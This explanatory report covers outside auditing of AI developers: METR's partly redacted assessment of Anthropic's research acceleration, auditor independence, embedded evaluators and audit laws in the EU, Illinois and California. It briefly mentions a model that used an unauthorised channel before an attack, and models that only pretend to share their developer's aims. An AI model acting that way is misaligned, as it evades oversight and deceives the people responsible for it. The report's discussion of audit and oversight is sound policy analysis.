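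METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. These estimates all concern well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can often grade, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

Insiders were a weak source on the central question. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up a whole project by the same amount, because an engineer who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run.

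The assessment describes October, so it can't by itself show that Anthropic was wrong about July. METR's criticism of the August report is better supported because it is based on the company's private figures from the same period.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

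The redactions also affect how far readers can rely on METR. Its estimate of two draws on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and the published benchmark results would also fit a much lower number. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving models and making them safer. An outside review can therefore face the same limits on scope and evidence as a company's own report.

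Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because they protected commercially sensitive details.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepting METR's conclusions but declining to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

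Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how to speed up AI research would help competitors. It is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason not to let anyone else check the estimate, because a second outside team could examine the same material under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it reached the same result.

METR had much less to check in some of its other work on the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

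As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it said in a filing for investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic then stated in an amended filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

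Companies can face expensive lawsuits if they mislead investors in such a filing, so they have a stronger reason to be careful than with a voluntary risk report. But the liability is to investors, and it covers safety problems only when they might affect the value of the company's shares.

### Internal audit

Some of these problems are easier to address if the people checking the company's claims don't answer to the people making them. Large companies and banks usually have an internal audit department for this purpose. Its staff work for the company but report to the board of directors, and they examine other departments without running any. The profession dates to the 1930s.

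Usually, a chief audit executive leads the internal audit department, and the board approves their appointment, pay and dismissal. The chief executive may handle everyday matters such as office space. The audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's greatest risks, and the board approves it, so an engineering manager who dislikes a finding can't cancel the audit or fire the auditor.

Gomez and colleagues apply this design to frontier developers and compare three ways of staffing it.

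| Staffing | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in-house | Secrets stay with employees, who also know the company well | Auditors depend on the company for their careers |
| An internal head with outside specialists | The company can limit the most sensitive access to a few people and bring in rare skills | The internal head still chooses and directs the specialists |
| Entirely outsourced | Auditors are further removed from the company's managers | More sensitive information leaves the company, and the auditors know it less well |

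The second arrangement seems the most practical for a frontier developer because few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Gomez and colleagues favour it for similar reasons.

Internal auditors, like outside ones, need to check faster-changing things more often. If a company puts out a major release every 110 days, an annual audit would typically miss two or three models. The company could examine its governance once a year, test its monitoring every quarter and test each model before its release, although the model tests are the most expensive and the most likely to delay a launch.

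An internal auditor with access to both versions of Anthropic's August report could have compared them before publication and asked why the public one left out the possibility that the company had passed a factor of two. If managers had refused to change it, the auditor could have told the board.

The board might have agreed with the managers. Its members have a duty to the company, and in a young business they may owe their seats to its founders. Internal auditors usually can't publish their findings or stop a release on their own. They are independent of the department they examine, but not of the company, and their salaries depend on its success.

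Customers and the public rarely see internal audit reports, so if a company announced that its internal auditors had approved a model, outsiders would be relying on the company's word.

Internal audit can nevertheless make outside audits faster. Financial auditors often use a company's internal audit records after checking that the department is competent and objective and repeating some of its work. An outside auditor of the CV system could use a year of monthly checks in the same way, as long as someone had already noticed that the recruiter was swapping out the French CVs.

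## How does third-party assurance work, and what makes an auditor independent?

A third-party auditor can report to people outside the company, which an internal auditor usually can't. The report's value still depends on the quality of the audit and the auditor's freedom to publish unfavorable findings.

Suppose the CV-screening system's developer has twelve hospital groups as customers. After the trouble with French CVs, the hospitals ask for an outside audit. The developer hires and pays an audit firm, and the hospitals will rely on the firm's report.

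### Accepting the engagement

An audit firm first looks for conflicts of interest. It asks whether any of its staff own shares in the developer, used to work there or have relatives there, and checks what else it has sold to the developer. If its consultants designed the developer's bias tests last year, its auditors would be judging their colleagues' work, and the firm should decline the audit. If one employee's sister works for the developer, the firm can probably accept the audit and keep that employee off the team.

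The firm also needs people who can do the work, including someone who reads French. It then agrees on the criteria with the developer. ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, calls for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, "At least 85% of suitable applicants with French CVs score 60 or more" would be specific enough, but "The software handles French CVs well" is too vague.

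An engagement letter then records the scope, the software version, the access the auditor will have, the level of assurance, the fee and who may read the report. The fee must not depend on the result. The developer may want to leave out French CVs to save money. The auditor could accept this narrower scope if the hospitals knew about it, but should refuse if they would assume the audit covered both languages.

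The auditor plans to spend the most time where a serious error is most likely, such as the developer's testing of updates. The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter to the hospitals (accountants call this materiality). A missing signature on a training record probably wouldn't change a hospital's decision, but a fall of ten percentage points in the share of suitable applicants who pass would.

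### Testing and correcting the facts

The team gathers records, interviews staff, runs tests, and writes down the evidence and reasoning behind each finding. An auditor at the firm who took no part in the work reviews the file before the firm signs anything.

The developer then sees a draft. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would limit the developer's response to correcting factual errors and pointing out omissions that affect the report. If the draft lists 40 French CVs in the developer's tests and the developer produces records of 400, the auditor checks the records and corrects the number. If the developer wants "not met" changed to "partly met" but has no new evidence, the auditor refuses. A list of every requested change, with the auditor's answer, lets a later reviewer see whether the developer persuaded the auditor to soften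 a conclusion.

### The opinion

Financial auditors express their conclusion as one of four standard opinions, and the same four can work for the CV system.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | There is enough evidence, and it shows no material failing | The system meets every criterion |
| Qualified | There is a material failing or gap in the evidence, but it affects only one part | The system meets every criterion except the one for French CVs |
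| Adverse | The failings are serious enough to undermine the whole | The system rejects 40% of suitable applicants in both languages |
| None given (a disclaimer) | So much evidence is missing that the auditor can't reach a conclusion | The developer won't let the auditor confirm which version the hospitals use |

A clean opinion covers only the audit's criteria. If none of them concerns age, a system that rejects most applicants over 50 could still get a clean opinion.

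Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely adopted set of audit opinions, so a reader may not know what a "pass" means or what to do about a "fail".

After a qualified opinion, the developer would agree to a repair date and the auditor would test French CVs again. The auditor also has a duty to act on later discoveries. If it learns in September that the developer gave it a specially prepared version of the system in June, it should tell the hospitals and withdraw the report.

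### Criterion audits

Lam and colleagues developed this procedure into what they call a criterion audit. Trained, accredited auditors use published criteria to judge a system against a law or other set of requirements, and they make at least part of the result public.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires little more than the calculation of impact ratios. In one set of 14 audit criteria written for the law, eight cover that calculation. Three cover whether someone in the company is responsible for managing bias and has carried out their duties, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks.

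The extra six are included because a correct calculation can measure the wrong thing. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of search results, an impact ratio based on who appears anywhere in the results would miss much of the problem. Lam and colleagues want the auditor who reads the risk assessment to share such findings with the auditor who checks the ratios.

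In Lam and colleagues' version, the auditee runs the tests and the auditor verifies them, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. This saves time for organisations with hundreds of algorithms. They also argue that auditors who run their own tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially. A second auditor can address this reasonable worry by reviewing the first one's work. Relying on the auditee's tests seems riskier. If the hospital had removed 100 rejected applicants from its records, staff could repeat the calculation in front of the auditor and get the same misleading ratio. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

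Everyone who wrote the paper works for BABL AI, a for-profit company that has used the framework in its own audits since 2022. They disclose this and write frankly about the weaknesses of their trade.

### A prototype for assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also examines why an organisation wanted a system and how it built it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced a chart of who is responsible for each stage, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people affected, a grading grid and a report template. The grid grades each stage, from the first idea to monitoring, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The whole system then gets one of four grades:

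1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of basic expectations.
3. It meets basic expectations, but there isn't enough evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The researchers tried this on two real systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. One described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". Another traced the project to the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance. One staff member who was meant to use it wanted to know its later effects but had no way to find out. Tests of the models alone would probably have missed all of this.

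Six practitioners also heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their views. Most thought the approach was sound and easy to learn, but some warned that assessors might judge the same system differently and that errors could be severe. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

This is early evidence that the interviews can find real problems. The study provides little evidence about the rest of the method, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation. They also tested their own method and had no other to compare it with. The main evidence for assessing a project early comes from the tagging tool, where the company had not consulted the intended users enough at the start.

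### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certifier first reads the organisation's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

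The certificate lists the parts of the organisation and the activities it covers. It shows customers that the organisation has a working process for finding and handling risks, but not that anyone outside the company tested a particular model or found it safe. The CV system's developer could have held a valid certificate in March while its software was rejecting experienced applicants with French CVs. A certifier might have asked why nobody tested the update in French, but certifiers look at a sample of records and might have picked a different update.

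ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so the value of a certificate depends on the certifier. Buyers can check whether a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, has accredited the certifier. For AI management systems, the accreditation body judges the certifier against two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about it. Under the general rules, a certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it.

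Accreditation bodies also review one another. Lam and colleagues borrow the phrase "regress of mistrust" for this pattern, in which every check creates another organisation that someone else has to check. Certification and accreditation help weed out unqualified certifiers, but an audit of management doesn't test a model, and adding another layer of review wouldn't change that.

### Where independence can fail

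An honest, competent auditor may still depend on the company for money, information or permission to publish.

| What the auditee controls | How it could affect the audit | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The auditor avoids findings that might lose the client | A fixed fee from a shared fund |
| The choice of auditor | The company picks a lenient firm, or replaces a strict one | A regulator assigns the auditor |
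| Scope | The company leaves out its weakest product | The report's users or a regulator set a minimum scope |
| Publication | The company delays the report or removes damaging facts | The auditor can publish, and a neutral person settles disputes over secrets |
| Future work | The auditor softens findings to win a consulting contract | A ban on selling other services to the same company |

If a developer pays its audit firm $60,000 a year and would normally keep it for another four years, an adverse opinion could cost the firm $240,000 in future fees. If a regulator assigned a different firm each year, the auditor would not be risking future fees from the developer.

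Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company looks for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. Lam and colleagues, who were selling AI audits themselves, warn that little stops AI auditors from competing to offer the easiest audit, and that an audit firm with stricter independence rules than the law requires puts its own business at risk.

An auditor can earn more from selling a client other services than from auditing it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after misleading investors about its debts.

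### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Working with the state regulator, the economists randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

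| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The experimenters, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Not routinely | Independent engineers repeated a random sample |
| Did pay depend on accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied.

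The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which could expect the heaviest penalties.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the new rules changed how auditors behaved, and that the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The overall result is strong evidence because the economists assigned plants at random, but they introduced several changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed.

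Repeating even a few measurements can deter false reports, just as re-running a sample of a developer's tests can expose misreported results.

### Would the same reforms work for AI?

AI developers also choose and pay their auditors, which can give the auditors the same incentive to please them. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a shared fund would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. The other parts of the scheme would suit some AI audits much better than others.

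An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney and expect a similar result. Likewise, a second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the hospital's database and catch any error the first auditor made. But two competent teams may disagree about whether a frontier model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Paying one team for agreeing with the other might reward it for guessing correctly what the other will report.

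Gujarat also had enough auditors for several hundred plants. There are few frontier developers and few teams that can examine them, so random assignment might send an inexperienced team or repeatedly send the same one. Finally, the plants reduced their emissions under a regulator that could punish them. More truthful audits may do less to change the behavior of a developer that faces no penalty for a bad result.

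According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a partnership, announced in December 2025, to sell AI services built on Claude. Accenture is large enough that losing the evaluation fee would hardly hurt it, but wanting to protect the partnership could still influence what it reports.

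Anthropic's legislative proposals are stricter. The Decoder reports that they would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and would create a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping".

Each way of funding audits has drawbacks. A pooled fund needs someone with the power to make every developer contribute. Government money can disappear when a new government disagrees with the work. Customers such as hospital groups could pay, but each would be tempted to wait for another to commission the report and then read it for free.

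### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would see as much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

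Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team internal access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders who see the information can instead publish their conclusions and some of the evidence. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

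The Hugging Face incident illustrates what close access could add. Evaluators already working at OpenAI might have heard in May that a model was using an unauthorised channel, and could have asked about it before the July attack. They might also have overlooked it, as OpenAI's own leaders did.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, says an evaluator may need to see a system's instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs to judge whether the whole system is dangerous.

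### Redaction, capture and the lack of a veto

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. This can be consistent with a promise of no editorial control if the company removes facts but doesn't change METR's conclusions. But as METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed, readers can't easily check a conclusion when the company has removed much of the key evidence. A neutral reviewer with access to both the original and the edited version could check whether each cut protected a real secret.

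Amodei cited banking as a precedent because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank regulation, objects that the comparison leaves out most of a supervisor's power (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026, a Chinese account of a CNBC report). Government examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in an extreme case, close, while embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company also picks them, controls what they see and may ignore them. Ziegler agrees that evaluators have no veto, but says they can record risks the developer missed and make sure it knows about them when it decides on a release.

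Hill does not present bank supervision as a model of success. It has not prevented major bank failures, and critics often accuse supervisors afterwards of having grown too close to the banks. Embedded evaluators could publish their findings, which bank examiners normally can't do because their reports are confidential.

Evaluators may also become too sympathetic to the company they examine, a problem known as capture. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules accountants follow would probably require METR to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

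Revocable access weakens an auditor's independence, because an evaluator whose access the developer can withdraw has a reason to soften its criticism. Social ties between evaluators and developers can also weaken independence. Those ties did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic's public risk report in November, but one critical finding is not enough to tell whether METR held back others. Rotating evaluators between developers would help, if there were enough evaluators. A rule requiring this could resemble the one in the United States that makes the partner who leads a public company's audit hand over after five years.

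Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. In November Amodei moved some way towards this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. A law could stop a company from withdrawing evaluators' access when it disliked a finding, but it would answer Hill only if it also gave someone the power to act on their findings.

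### Can staff speak freely to evaluators?

Auditors learn much less from access to a company's office if the people who work there are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why, as the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

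OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

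It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right. A company can reasonably forbid staff to send confidential files through an insecure channel, even to an evaluator it has invited. It could also use such a rule as a pretext to punish someone for telling an evaluator too much. Other employees can't easily tell which happened either, and some may now say less to evaluators either way. An auditor who hears no complaints at a company after an event like this should not take that as good evidence that nobody has any.

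A written agreement made before the work begins could prevent some of this. It could state which staff may speak to the evaluators, what they may share and through which channel, and bar managers from sitting in on interviews. It could also require someone outside the employee's chain of command to review any discipline that involves contact with an evaluator. The evaluators could then cite this procedure if a source suddenly lost their job.

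### Too few qualified auditors

Anthropic expects its evaluators to know how to assess frontier models and how such tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also says they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. Each condition reduces the number of people who qualify, because many with the right skills have worked for a developer, own its shares or hope to work there.

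Krywko reports that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Skills learned on one generation of models may therefore be out of date for the next. For ordinary hiring tools, the problem is a lack of training. Lam and colleagues write that most auditors learn on the job, with little instruction in how to make difficult judgements. Financial auditors have standards for deciding how much evidence is enough, and AI auditors could adopt many of these while learning the technical side separately.

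More access won't help a team much if it lacks the right skills. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Firms can combine specialists, so that an accountant checks the records and a machine-learning researcher tests the model. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they have examined would protect independence, but it might put off some of the few people who can do the work.

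### Who should oversee the auditors?

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress took oversight of public-company auditors away from the accounting profession. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register audit firms, set standards, inspect the firms' work and punish firms for bad audits. Fees from public companies and brokers fund most of the board's work, so an audit firm can't reduce its budget by refusing to pay.

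AI auditing has no body with comparable powers. Lam and colleagues argue that their audits need regulators who can appoint independent parties, certify standards and enforce the law. A board could also license AI auditors, assign them to developers, hold the shared fund that pays them, and rule on disputed redactions. Some of these jobs would conflict. A board that had assigned an auditor might be slow to admit the auditor was incompetent, so separate staff should handle discipline.

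*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the US government was considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry. The comparison is to FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The regulator would judge models directly, rather than judging auditors as an audit board would. If it relied on outside evaluators' reports, it would still need to know which evaluators to trust.

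Industry influence would be a risk in either case. Lam and colleagues warn that companies may try to shape auditing standards in their own favor, and frontier developers employ many of the people best able to write those standards. A board would also compete with developers and audit firms for staff. The board could start by repeating a random sample of audits of hiring tools, where the arithmetic is easy to check, and publishing the names of firms whose results it could not reproduce.

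## Where do laws and agreements require an outside auditor?

In December 2026, most AI developers could still choose whether to hire an outside auditor. A few narrow rules already required one, such as New York City's law on hiring tools. The European Union and Illinois had passed broader laws, but their requirements for outside auditors had not yet taken effect. A voluntary European code of practice and an accord between the White House and six companies covered the most capable models.

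The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are outside assessors that a member state designates. The table compares this approach with the other three.

| | EU AI Act, notified bodies | EU code of practice | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | Only on developers that sign | Yes | No |
| Who faces an outside examination? | Providers of some biometric systems and of AI in some regulated products | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic |
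| When? | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028, and after a substantial change | Before release, with further access afterwards | Every year from 2028 | The companies must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Against what? | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The risks the developer has to assess | The law's own rules and the developer's published safety framework | The company's internal controls |
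| By whom? | A notified body that the provider chooses | Qualified, independent evaluators | A third party that the developer chooses and pays | An "external auditor", undefined |
| With what access? | Documents and data, and the model's parameters as a last resort | The model, including versions with fewer safeguards | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No terms among the published deadlines |
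| What is published? | For biometric systems, certificate details in an EU database, part of it closed to the public | A summary, where needed to reduce risk | A summary and a redacted copy of the report | No terms among the published deadlines |

### Which systems need a notified body in Europe?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data and made the system accurate enough for its purpose. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out this check, called a conformity assessment, without an outside auditor.

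| System | Who assesses it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if those standards don't exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
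| AI in products such as medical devices, where product law already calls for an outside assessment | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The biometric systems in the table identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. If the police or immigration authorities will use such a system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

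Amendments in 2026 delayed the start for listed uses, originally August 2026, and for products, originally August 2027, largely because the standards were not ready. A system already on sale by the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

The CV-screening system counts as high-risk because it filters job applicants, but its developer can self-certify it without an outside auditor. The developer checks its own quality procedures, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, confirms that it built the system as documented, and signs a declaration. A company that sells software for reading shoppers' emotions from their faces, however, may need an outside assessment by a notified body.

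According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited the role of outside assessment, at least for the first few years, because existing certifiers had mostly worked on product safety and other AI systems pose different risks. Their worry about the supply of assessors was reasonable, but the limit leaves self-assessment in place for hiring tools, whose failures outsiders rarely see.

A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It can look at the training and test data, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's unconvincing. It can inspect the model's parameters only after other reasonable methods have failed. This assessment is broader than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers only the organisation's management. The notified body's certificate lasts up to four years, during which it returns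 for periodic audits. The notified body can't have helped to design the system or advised the provider on it. However, the provider still chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so some of the incentives that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat remain.

The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The developer judges first whether a change qualifies. The CV system's developer thought its March software update was a routine improvement, so it would probably have seen no need for a new assessment.

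### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce serious risks, but the Act itself doesn't require an outsider to take part in the evaluation.

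The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must have expertise in that risk and protect confidential information.

There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for an evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few teams can examine frontier models.

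After release, signatories give outside evaluators free access to the model for further research. Their access covers the most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning.

Under the code, the developer decides what the results mean, so the code's checks are evaluations rather than audits. The developer then sends a report to the Commission's AI Office, which judges whether the developer has complied. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

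OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act, but they can propose other ways to show that they do.

### Illinois: an annual audit of the developer

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates tried and failed to get the same requirement into the two earlier laws.

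Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models used only internally.

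The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028. A company that later grows large enough for the law to cover it has 90 days to start complying.

The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help novices make biological weapons, and to delay the model's release if the novices succeed on more than 20% of tasks. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests, what the results were and whether it delayed any model that exceeded the limit.

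If the company had set the limit at 80%, the auditor could still find that it had complied. The law requires a developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. The auditor also has no duty to test a model. The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit, although it must publish them and must justify any material change within 30 days.

The report must explain any material departures from the rules, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It also names everyone who worked on the audit, describes their methods and the information they reviewed, and discloses conflicts of interest.

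Under the law's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The developer can also choose a new auditor each year, so it could shop for a favorable opinion.

Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. But there is no agreed test for whether an AI developer has "substantially complied", so two competent firms could reach different conclusions from the same records.

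### What the public and the state can see

In Illinois, an auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes would struggle to document the evidence for a later reviewer.

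Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

The state may not automatically see much more of the report than the public does. The Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general and the state emergency management agency access to it on request, but "with redactions". Another part of the law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain some full reports. If officials can see only the redacted version, nobody outside the company and its auditor can check whether the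 redactions were justified.

A developer that fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit at their second assurance level would cost about that much at the low end. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though bad publicity and repeated penalties might persuade it to.

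### California and Virginia: auditors before audits

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to have an audit. One of them, SB 813, explicitly doesn't make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state, according to the legal text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

SB 813 instead gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The criteria will cover each applicant's technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. An organisation can lose the designation for misleading statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity. It can charge the company it examines market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Working groups that help develop the standards must include AI safety experts and engineers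 from competing AI companies.

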